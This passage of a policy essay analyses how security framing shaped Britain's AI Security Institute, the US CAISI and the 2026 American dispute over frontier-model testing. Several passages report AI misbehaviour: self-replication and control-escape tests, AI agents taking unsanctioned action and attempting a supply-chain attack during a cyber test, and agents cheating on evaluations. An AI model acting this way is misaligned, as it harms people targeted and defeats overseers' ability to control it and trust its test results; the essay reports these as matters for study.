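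Cuéllar reports that Coast Guard hours fell by 43% for marine safety and 64% for marine environmental protection. Those figures come from a senator's office and cover the year to March 2003. The Coast Guard joined the Department of Homeland Security only that month, so the reorganization cannot have caused most of the drop. The September 11 attacks had already shifted the Coast Guard's work toward security. The new department may have sustained that shift, since Defense Daily's *IG* reported that in fiscal year 2009 the Coast Guard spent more time on homeland security than on its other missions for the eighth year running, and that the gap was still widening.

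GAO compared fiscal year 2003 with the period before the attacks and found that hours for port and coastal security rose by 1,220%, while those for search and rescue fell by 22% and those for domestic fisheries by 26%. The largest fall, 44%, was in hours for intercepting illegal drugs, even though that programme officially counted as homeland security. The gains went mainly to the task closest to preventing another attack, which suggests that blame directs attention more than the word "security" does.

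Fewer hours did not clearly mean worse results. GAO reviewed eight programmes and found that results had stayed stable or improved in seven, while data for the eighth were not yet available. The Coast Guard saved over 87% of mariners in distress, above its target of 85%, despite spending fewer hours on rescue. Its officials credited better intelligence, technology and cooperation with other agencies, but could provide little evidence for this. Cuéllar answers that some of the measures were poor. The fisheries measure, for instance, counted compliance only on boats that the Coast Guard had boarded, so illegal fishing could have increased without affecting it. His own figures fall most steeply for the two programmes whose work is mostly not counted in the hours. It is therefore easier to show that the Coast Guard neglected some of its work than that the public was harmed.

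In *Organizing Attention*, May, Workman and Jones (2008) traced how federal agencies attended to terrorism from the 1980s until after the 2001 attacks. They describe how concentrating authority at the top of the new Department of Homeland Security gives leaders much less control over policy than it seems to, because leaders can attend to only a few things at once. This implies that decisions about natural hazards such as floods and hurricanes may be delayed if they have to go through a few people who are focused on terrorism.

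*Widespread Policy Disruption* (May, Sapotichne and Workman, 2009) examined several areas of public risk over 25 years and found less disruption than the size of the reorganization suggested. Policymakers paid attention to terrorism in several areas, but policymaking did not increase in all of them, and federal agencies' involvement changed less than one might have expected. Established networks of officials, committees and interest groups absorbed much of the shock.

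Roberts found in 2004 that FEMA had successfully resisted political leaders' plan to make counterterrorism its priority, because of its strong reputation for handling natural disasters. Perrow (2005) argued in *Using Organizations* that counterterrorism had since depleted FEMA's budget and skills for natural disasters, as it had once before under President Ronald Reagan. In July 2005, the president of the state emergency managers' association wrote to senators that FEMA's mission of preparing for all types of disaster had been "forgotten", according to the History News Network. Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans the next month. FEMA's failures there had several causes, and the storm would have strained any agency, but Roberts's confidence now looks premature. An agency's staff may still believe in its mission after losing the money and skills to carry it out.

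The Department of Homeland Security is a limited analogy for AI. It was created after an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people, and no AI incident has had a comparable effect on officials. It also put civilian and security work under one secretary, whereas separate agencies with their own missions still handle most civilian questions about AI. The closest parallel is a testing office whose small staff has to cover hacking, weapons, bias and reliability. If the parallel holds, some of these subjects could remain on the office's official list of tasks after its staff stopped working on them.

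The word "security" has also had the opposite effect. In 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt placed health and welfare programmes in a new Federal Security Agency. *‘Securing’ the Nation* (Cuéllar, 2009) shows that officials used the ambiguity of "security" to build support for social welfare and regulation. An AI office with "security" in its name could in principle use the word to build support for protecting workers or consumers, if the people who run it understand the word that broadly.

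### Agency rivalry and military AI

Andrew Imbrie, a former State Department official, applied these theories to AI in his 2019 article for War on the Rocks. He was mainly interested in why the Defense Department adopts new technology so slowly. He borrowed the political scientist Michael Horowitz's distinction between *sustaining* technologies, such as software that sorts through surveillance footage, which help people do their existing jobs, and *disruptive* ones, such as systems that manage a battle on their own, which threaten the status of whole professions. Imbrie expected the services to resist disruptive technologies, and cited the Navy's decision not to turn its X-47B drone into a regular programme.

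He also set out four conditions under which agencies strongly influence policy. Agencies have more influence in calm periods than in a crisis, when people defer to the president, and more in drafting and carrying out a policy than in choosing it. Career staff tend to defend an agency's long-term outlook more than political appointees do. Agencies also have more say over how to divide scarce resources than over whether to use force. In 2019 these conditions suggested a large role for agencies in AI policy, because governments had declared AI a priority and were working out the details, and few leaders understood the technology.

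The first condition implies that if someone succeeds in presenting AI as an emergency, power should move towards the president and agencies' missions should matter less, although Imbrie did not discuss this. Securitization and agency mission would then explain different periods. But the Homeland Security case suggests that a president who acts during an emergency can change what agencies do for years afterwards.

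Seven years later, the armed forces' use of AI looks much as Imbrie's distinction would predict. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the American military's AI systems are mostly narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. They greatly increased the speed and scale of airstrikes in Iran but did not change how the United States fights. This is imperfect evidence for the distinction, because the Carnegie Endowment describes many barriers to adoption, and technical limits could produce the same pattern. Drones, for example, still need a lot of help from their pilots.

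Another recent study gives the theories less support. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, traced how the United States has tried to control the private companies behind autonomous weapons. They explain that approaches drawing on realism or bureaucratic politics would predict that the state builds its own central capacity and relies less on companies. Instead, the government began by building capacity jointly with companies, turned to soft regulation, tried to centralize, and then moved to hard regulation. Johansen and Kruck attribute these shifts to a trade-off, in which companies are more useful when the state leaves them alone but officials also want control. Rapid technical change pushes officials to loosen control while rivalry with other powers pushes them to tighten it, and no arrangement satisfies them for long. An agency's mission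 usually changes slowly, so it does not easily explain three changes of approach.

All of this work concerns how governments acquire and control AI, so it tests the theories of routine and rivalry better than the claim that an agency's mission determines which risks its officials see. The closest evidence for that claim in AI still comes from Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who coded American documents but could not separate an agency's mandate from its subject matter.

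### Presidents, loose predictions and independent officials

Stephen Krasner attacked Allison's approach in a 1972 essay, *Are Bureaucracies Important?* He argued that presidents choose the heads of agencies, decide whom to listen to, and can overrule their subordinates. An agency that seems powerful may be dealing with something the president doesn't care about. Krasner also worried that blaming the bureaucracy lets elected leaders escape responsibility. Recent AI policy gives him some support. Lutnick, a presidential appointee, changed CAISI's name and emphasis in 2025. CAISI stayed inside NIST, so NIST's culture as a measurement agency cannot have caused the change.

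The Homeland Security case also supports Krasner, at least if Cohen and colleagues are right that the president deliberately gave agencies new duties to change what they did. But moving an agency to a department with different priorities would achieve nothing if missions had no effect. Presidents also have little time. They may decide that the government should test frontier models, but somebody else writes the list of dangers to test for, and the president is unlikely to read it.

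Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond argued in *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992) that the models are too loose to yield firm predictions. According to War on the Rocks, they found that the theories of the 1970s ignored hierarchy and relied on doubtful assumptions, such as that presidents have to bargain with their subordinates. With so many interests and bargains to choose from, an analyst can explain almost any outcome after the fact. In 2026, for example, US Treasury Secretary Bessent was following his department's mission when he called in the banks, and one could say he was expanding its authority when he pressed for action on other infrastructure. It is hard to think of anything he could have done that would have counted against the theory.

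Researchers can fix this by stating their prediction first. In the four-office example, the theory would be wrong if the intelligence agency opened its response with bookkeeping jobs, or if the labour ministry opened with foreign hackers. They would also have to establish each agency's mission from independent evidence, such as hiring records or interviews like those Roberts conducted. Inferring the mission from an agency's statements about AI and then using it to explain those statements would be circular.

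In a 1992 review of Allison's models, David Welch found that officials often fail to argue for their agency's interest. During the missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara came to favour a naval blockade, while Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon wanted to bomb the missile sites. Neither position was predictable from the man's department. The military chiefs did argue for an attack, as the theory would predict, but they had spent their whole careers in the services, whereas McNamara had run the Ford Motor Company and Dillon had been a banker.

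That difference suggests limiting the theory to people who have worked in an agency long enough to absorb its outlook. New AI offices are a difficult case, because staff recently hired from companies or universities may still see risks as they did there. Researchers could follow testers who move from a standards body to an intelligence agency and compare what they write about similar models before and after the move. If their concerns stay the same, the earlier differences between the agencies probably came from whom each one hired. If their concerns change within a year or two, as the budget examiner's did, the agency is probably changing which risks they see.

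## Which AI risks the security label brings forward and which it drops

Britain and the United States removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI-testing institutes in February and June 2025, respectively. Both institutes kept testing frontier models, so comparing their work before and after the change gives a rough test of the claim that a security label changes which risks officials see.

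The claim is that officials who treat AI as a security issue give more attention to risks that involve an adversary, a weapon or an attack, and less to diffuse harms. Diffuse harms build up through many ordinary decisions, without an attacker. Examples are discrimination by hiring software, job losses, and the concentration of power in a few companies. An institute could confirm the first part of the claim and refute the second by hiring a weapons team while its other teams carried on as before. The second part therefore needs separate evidence that someone stopped or reduced work on a diffuse harm because of the security label.

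Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system, is a hard case because it could threaten human survival but has no human enemy. A security label would probably bring this risk forward if officials respond to how much is at stake, but they would probably neglect it if they look for an attacker.

### What left the British remit

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up AISI in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four subjects for the institute's early tests: capabilities that could help someone do harm, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Effects on society included biased outputs, systemic discrimination and damage to democracy. In the foreword, the minister also mentioned upheaval in labour markets and the danger that AI would concentrate unaccountable power in a few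 hands, but neither was among the subjects for testing.

Peter Kyle, Technology Secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In the press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers said that AISI would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and AISI would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

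This fits the first half of the claim, because all the named risks involve a culprit. But fraud does not threaten the state's survival, so ministers were using "security" more broadly than the Copenhagen School does, to mean protection from people who intend harm.

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle explained the exclusions by saying that AISI's staff were scientists, not politicians, and were not deciding what counted as bias. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination. In the terms of securitization theory, he was leaving bias to ordinary politics. The government as a whole dropped nothing if its other programmes dealt with bias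 as well as AISI would have, but Kyle did not say that any of them would test frontier models for it.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, said he was "deeply concerned" about the exclusion. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes his warning that harms the government had promised to address might now go unaddressed, and that it was unclear whether anyone else had a plan for them. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* carries a longer version of his statement, in which he also mentions AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking group Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

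Defenders replied that little had changed. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Kyle said its work "won't change", and in a written statement published by the UK Parliament he said the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had.

The record partly supports them. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*, written for the summit Sunak hosted in November 2023, had already singled out misuse and loss of control as the two risks to discuss. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists its blog posts back to February 2024, and no title or summary mentions bias or discrimination, before or after the renaming. An update on its tests in May 2024 covered hacking, chemistry, biology, autonomous agents and safeguards. Titles are a crude guide, since a general post about testing may discuss bias further down. But they suggest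 that AISI had narrowed its work while it still had "safety" in its name, and that Kyle mainly withdrew a promise rather than closing an existing programme.

Politics may also explain the choice of exclusions. The announcement came in the same week that Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit declaration. Kyle excluded bias and freedom of speech by name, but on security grounds alone he would have excluded job losses as firmly as bias. The Trump administration was particularly hostile to anything it regarded as censorship of AI. A wish to stay on good terms with Washington would explain Kyle's selection better than the word "security" does, although none of the British statements mentions such a motive.

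### What the American centre took on

CAISI's 2025 name contains neither "safety" nor "security", so the security label appears only in its tasks, which focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. They also include assessing international competition in AI.

Lutnick's accompanying statement is hard to interpret. After complaining about regulation "under the guise of national security", he promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, but in the next sentence he promised that AI systems would remain secure by "our national security standards". Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory" in an opinion piece the next day. Perhaps Lutnick was objecting only to a broad use of the label. If so, he was accusing his predecessors of using security to bring more risks under government control, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. Roosevelt's officials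 did something similar with the Federal Security Agency. But Lutnick named no rule or agency, so his accusation is hard to check.

In July, Carvao interpreted the renaming as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. But Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thought the centre's "core mission" had survived under a new name, as MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson then asked lawmakers to give the centre enough money and authority, so he had a reason to stress that it still did its old job. The centre did survive, however, with model testing as its main work.

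Its tasks changed even less when it took its third name. NIST's current page repeats the June 2025 task list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### What the two institutes have worked on since

The first benchmark from CAISI's partnership with Scale AI, a standardized test called DualChem, appeared in October 2026. It has 600 questions about realistic chemistry problems whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. Models usually answered a question even when they recognized that it might be dangerous. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

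Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry. This supports the claim of narrowing, but Scale had asked which *national security* area to start with, so discrimination and jobs were not among the options. The timing also complicates the claim, because Scale and the centre announced their partnership in February 2025, four months before Lutnick renamed the centre, and FedScoop does not report when the government made its choice. Fenkell added that Scale could easily build similar tests in any field officials cared about. He was promoting his company's services, but if he is right, officials who wanted a test for discrimination could have one.

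AISI's research on persuasion is the best evidence against narrowing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Five of its eight authors listed AISI as an affiliation. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, although the debaters included four world champions and had picked the topics and researched them in advance.

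Coaching the debaters to face the AI did not close the gap between them. The gap closed only when the researchers also made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, which suggests the AI had been winning by supplying more information. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

Persuasion is only partly a diffuse harm. Hackenburg and colleagues mention scams and disinformation, which have culprits, but also the prospect that campaigns with the best AI will defeat rivals that have better arguments. That would concentrate political power without any attack. Because persuasion can be described as either an attack or a diffuse harm, AISI could keep studying it under either name. A biased hiring program would be much harder to describe as an attack.

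Other published work supports the same conclusion. In May 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* set out six areas of risk: hacking, crime, dangerous science, autonomous systems, "societal resilience" and "human influence". AISI's blog has carried four posts under the heading of human influence since the renaming, compared with one before. In February 2026, AISI also reported on a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit. The study measured how much AI helps people do their work, not how many might lose their jobs.

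| Risk | Adversary, weapon or attack? | AISI since February 2025 | CAISI's published tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Yes | Many published tests | Named |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Tests, with some details withheld | Named |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Yes | New team | Not named |
| Persuasion | Sometimes | Large experiments | Only as foreign influence |
| Loss of control | No human adversary | Dedicated research and tests | Not named |
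| Job losses | No | Pilot study of productivity | Not named |
| Discrimination | No | Excluded as a focus | Not named |
| Concentration of power | No | Not one of the six areas | Not named |

CAISI's tasks closely fit both halves of the claim that the security label brings some risks forward and drops others. AISI's work fits the first half well, but discrimination is the only risk it has clearly dropped. AISI states in its research agenda that it cannot publish all its methods and aims, and it leaves out the details of its work on dangerous science, so a comparison based on published work probably understates how much of AISI's effort goes into weapons.

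The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also moved from the science department to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to its official page. Any later change in its priorities could come from that move rather than from its new name.

### Where loss of control fell

Kyle treated loss of control as a security risk. In Munich he said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs", which is close to the grammar of security. In his letter to the committee, he repeated that risks might come "from the models themselves". But he asked for no exceptional measures against the companies that build these models, and he assured his audience that AISI's tests were not a barrier to selling AI.

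The work of the AI Security Institute (AISI) matched his words. Its 2025 agenda describes a team that studies whether models can escape the measures meant to control them, with 50 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reported that models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years, although no model had yet tried to replicate without prompting. In February 2026, AISI announced the first 60 projects of a £27 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

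An accident in 2026 showed how hard it is to separate loss of control from hacking. During a routine cyber test, AISI's AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. In October AISI published an investigation into why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means breaking into a target through software the target relies on. No human attacker was involved. The testers set out to measure hacking and found a failure of control, so an institute that focuses on cybersecurity can still notice the other danger.

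In the United States, loss of control is much less visible. CAISI's tasks mention covert, malicious behaviour by AI systems, but only in systems made by adversaries. CAISI is also asked to focus on "demonstrable" risks, which puts loss of control at a disadvantage because its worst form has never occurred. The capability threshold in Trump's June 2026 order covers only hacking. However, the list of risks in CAISI's tasks begins with "such as", so the agency may study others, and its research blog has a post about AI agents that cheat on evaluations. Cheating is a natural subject for a measurement agency because it makes test scores unreliable. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its own cyber tests.

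AISI, which has "security" in its name, therefore kept loss of control, while the institute without the word left it off its list. The label alone cannot explain this. AISI had made loss of control a priority in 2023 and had hired specialists in AI safety, so its staff had a reason to keep working on the subject whatever ministers called the institute. Agency mission fits this better, although Kyle could have excluded loss of control, as he excluded bias, and chose not to.

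### Whether security use lowers safety standards

A different criticism is that officials who ask what an enemy could do with a model may forget to ask how often it fails when their own armed forces use it. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that the rush to adopt AI for national security weakens the standards that protect soldiers and civilians. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry.

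Khlaaf and Myers West begin with nuclear power. During the Cold War, engineers such as Chauncey Starr estimated the risks of new technology, while elected representatives and regulators decided how much risk the public should bear. Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Nobody has agreed on such limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West contend that AI companies and safety organizations have set their own standards instead, and have justified rapid adoption by citing a race with China and speculative existential risks.

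They also accuse these groups of changing the meaning of engineering terms. A *safety case* is traditionally an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific setting. AI developers have used the term for general claims, such as that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe. A defence official who recognizes the term might then approve a system that nobody has shown to be reliable. Military standards influence civilian ones, so the damage could spread to policing or energy.

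The point about terminology is the most convincing. At the strictest level of one engineering scale they cite, a safety function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Kyle said in Munich that people could get around the safeguards of every model AISI had tested. Deliberate evasion differs from accidental failure, but a developer could hardly claim that such safeguards meet the engineering standard. An army also cannot use a test of whether a model helps terrorists to estimate how often the model will mistranslate an intercepted phone call.

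Still, the two traditions are less separate than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. They list AISI among the bodies that evaluate general capabilities instead of using established safety methods. But AISI's agenda, published the same year, describes mapping the risks of autonomous AI with techniques from the nuclear and aviation industries, including fault tree analysis, which traces a failure back to its possible causes.

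The historical step is weaker, because Starr himself observed that military organizations, more than democratic governments, put the welfare of the group ahead of risks to individuals. If so, armed forces accepted greater risks to individuals long before anyone talked of an AI race.

The claim that talk of a race leads to lower standards is the least certain part of the argument. The main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Defense Department set up to decide how to evaluate general-purpose AI models. The task force judged models by broad capabilities. The department followed it with a unit for rapid experimentation and published little about how that unit would test models. This shows secrecy and perhaps haste, but not which standard the unit applied. The Navy's chief information officer advised against using commercial models in operations, so at least one senior official was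 cautious. The gravest example is Israel's use of AI to help select targets in Gaza, despite the models' known errors in Arabic. But Israel was fighting a war, not racing China, so the case is better evidence that armies under pressure use unreliable AI than that talk of a race leads them to use it.

The description of dangerous capabilities as speculative is also out of date, as Mythos and AISI's accident both show. The argument about reliability still holds, because a model can be very good at hacking and yet misidentify a target.

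When Kyle renamed AISI, Khlaaf's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) welcomed signs that the institute might examine military uses of AI, but warned against superficial checks "under the banner of security". Khlaaf worried that AISI would do its security work badly, whereas Birtwistle's concern was that it would do too much security work and too little else.

### Public worry and agency attention

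Critics made a related complaint about talk of existential risk before either renaming. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If frightening stories distract people from present harms, a security label might too.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely those outcomes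 were and how much they would matter.

Headlines about existential risk raised respondents' belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and in the first study they raised the belief that AI could cause these harms. Respondents considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read.

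One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third study. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes from the experiments that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That conclusion is fair for newspaper readers in the minutes after they see a headline, but the experiments did not test months of repeated coverage, or stories about foreign hackers, which would be closer to a security label.

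We can also learn little from them about agencies, which have to divide their staff between risks. An agency's choices last longer, since an institute that has hired hackers will mostly produce findings about hacking, and those findings become reasons to hire more hackers. A minister can also remove a subject from an institute's remit in one sentence, as Kyle did with bias, even if the public worries about it as much as before.

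Hoes and Gilardi also asked people in the first two studies to rank risks, which forces a choice more like the one an agency faces, but their article concentrates on the ratings. To learn whether the label diverted AISI or CAISI, researchers would need records of staff time and spending on each risk before and after the renamings. GAO made a similar comparison of hours for the Coast Guard.

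## Who gained authority in the American dispute of 2026 over testing frontier models

At the start of 2026, an AI developer that wanted the American government to test a frontier model went to CAISI, in the Commerce Department. By December, the NSA's director had authority over which models qualified for a special government review, the Director of National Intelligence was running the president's AI task force, and CAISI's staff were reporting informally to the White House. This broadly fits the claim that labeling an issue a security matter changes who has authority over it. But the claim doesn't explain why the Treasury became so powerful in AI policy, or how the Commerce Department regained influence in June with a letter that took two AI models off the market.

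### The warning about Mythos

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. The company said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Anthropic limited access to about 40 organizations, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, these trusted partners could use Mythos to look for weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool.

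Anthropic was the first securitizing actor in the dispute, or nearly the first. It did not ask the government for emergency powers, but officials took its warning further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the bank chiefs that day, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, joined him. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that the two officials wanted the banks to know about the risk and defend their systems. Many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting, which made the summons easier to arrange.

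Bessent was part of the audience for Anthropic's warning and then became a securitizing actor himself. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), he later persuaded White House chief of staff Susie Wiles that Mythos could affect the financial sector, and she helped reopen contact with Anthropic. The public had little part in this. A few senior officials were the people whose acceptance mattered, the kind of enabling audience that Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka recommend looking for.

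Contact needed reopening because the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in early March, after the company refused to relax its limits on military uses of its models. Kanchwala reported in April that the NSA, which is part of that department, was using Mythos anyway. The NSA employs many hackers and is unlikely to have worked around its own department's blacklist for a model that could not hack, so its use of Mythos is good evidence that Anthropic's warning was more than advertising. It also shows that the security agencies were not acting as a single bloc.

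### Three sides in May

By early May, the White House was considering an executive order to give the government a formal role in vetting new models. Its cyber office was separately drafting rules under which the Pentagon would safety-test any model that federal, state or local governments wanted to use, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested approving AI models the way the government approves medicines.

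On 5 May, CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it evaluate their models before and after release, and that it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, explained the agreements by saying that "independent, rigorous measurement science is essential" to understanding frontier AI. Fall had recently replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who was reportedly pushed out after four days as director.

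CAISI removed the announcement from its website that Friday. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) repeats the *Washington Post*'s explanation that the White House had shown "sensitivity" about it. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, CAISI's staff were told to take the page down but not why. The removal embarrassed CAISI but did not cancel the agreements, which CSIS still listed in June.

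National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross proposed an evaluation centre in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies. Commerce Department officials objected. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) reported that the administration was sharply divided and quoted one source who called the dispute a "knife fight".

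National security officials argued that intelligence agencies should examine, before release, any model capable of attacking computer systems. Commerce officials replied that developers would stop cooperating voluntarily if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would regard the tests as a weapon. Aides sympathetic to the industry thought both plans could slow American companies down.

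This third group prevailed at first. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May, with technology executives present, but cancelled the signing hours beforehand. He said the order might have weakened America's lead in AI. The investor David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI adviser until earlier that year, had reportedly raised concerns about it.

### What the June order assigns, and to whom

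Trump signed Executive Order 14409 privately on 2 June. Section 3 of the White House's published text puts three departments in charge of a new testing system: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the NSA's director, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The three had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and design a voluntary framework for developers. They had to consult the White House chief of staff through the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST.

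The most important decision belongs to the NSA's director, who sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order lists the officials he must consult on this, and neither the Commerce Secretary nor NIST's director is among them. NIST therefore has a say in designing the tests but no guaranteed say in setting the threshold. The order names neither CAISI nor the Director of National Intelligence, so Cairncross's proposed centre was not adopted.

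The wording leaves some doubt about whether the NSA's director only sets the threshold or also decides whether each model meets it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* describes him as deciding which systems meet it. But another clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model qualifies, without naming an office.

Because the threshold is based only on hacking ability, it would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government, but it may also decline. Section 3 states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

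BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, compared the signed order with the May draft and found two notable differences. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, though some industry officials wanted 14. Under the draft, the lead departments would also have consulted NIST's director directly, while under the signed order they consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through that director. NIST is part of Commerce, so the department was already included in the consultation, and the change raised its representation to cabinet level.

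The Next Web describes the May draft very differently, saying that it gave CAISI a formal mandate and required developers to report to the government. If that were right, CAISI would have lost a great deal in twelve days. But CSIS, which also compared the signed order with a leaked draft, found the two largely similar and describes model-sharing as voluntary in both.

Sacks obtained the shorter review and helped keep the framework voluntary, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). He and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council also pushed for the clause against licensing. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, nevertheless thought Sacks had "lost the war", because Trump signed nearly the same document. Both accounts can be right, because the aides who favoured the industry limited the government's powers, and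 the security agencies and the Treasury received most of those that remained.

### Changes between June and December

On 5 June, Trump issued a related directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It directed defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, as the Congressional Research Service explains. It also gave the NSA's AI Security Center a role in helping companies protect data centres and advanced AI. The NSA was now responsible for judging some of the models it had been told to adopt.

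A week later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department made the most forceful intervention of the year. Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported. The department withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

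The June order's clause against licensing did not prevent this. It only bars reading section 3 as a source of licensing power, and a later section preserves departments' existing legal powers. Commerce used its export controls, and parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 as a result. A civilian department had thus interrupted the work of the agency that seemed to have beaten it ten days earlier. Axios reported that Lutnick had previously been out of favour, partly for a poor grasp of his department's jurisdiction, and that the letter "put him back in the game."

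In August, the White House finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it. People briefed on its contents told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that various officials, rather than a single agency, would review models. But the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on 27 August, "We want access to all the models." Defense One notes that access could mean testing an unreleased model or using a finished one. Kosiba's remark clearly shows that the NSA wanted access, but he did not say whether any developer had yet supplied a model under the framework.

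On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, less than a week after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, was to lead it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer and competition regulator, as joint head, but other reports mention only Clayton. Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The group has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to consider cybersecurity, biological security, standards and how companies report breaches (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*).

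PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on 8 November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. CAISI remained part of the Commerce Department.

| Office | Role in the June order | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Sets the threshold and jointly leads the testing system | Says it wants access to all models |
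| Treasury | Jointly leads the testing system and leads a clearinghouse for software flaws | Bessent joins the Super Intelligence Force |
| Commerce, including NIST and CAISI | Consulted on the tests, but not listed for the threshold | Restricts two Anthropic models for 18 days; CAISI staff report informally to the White House |
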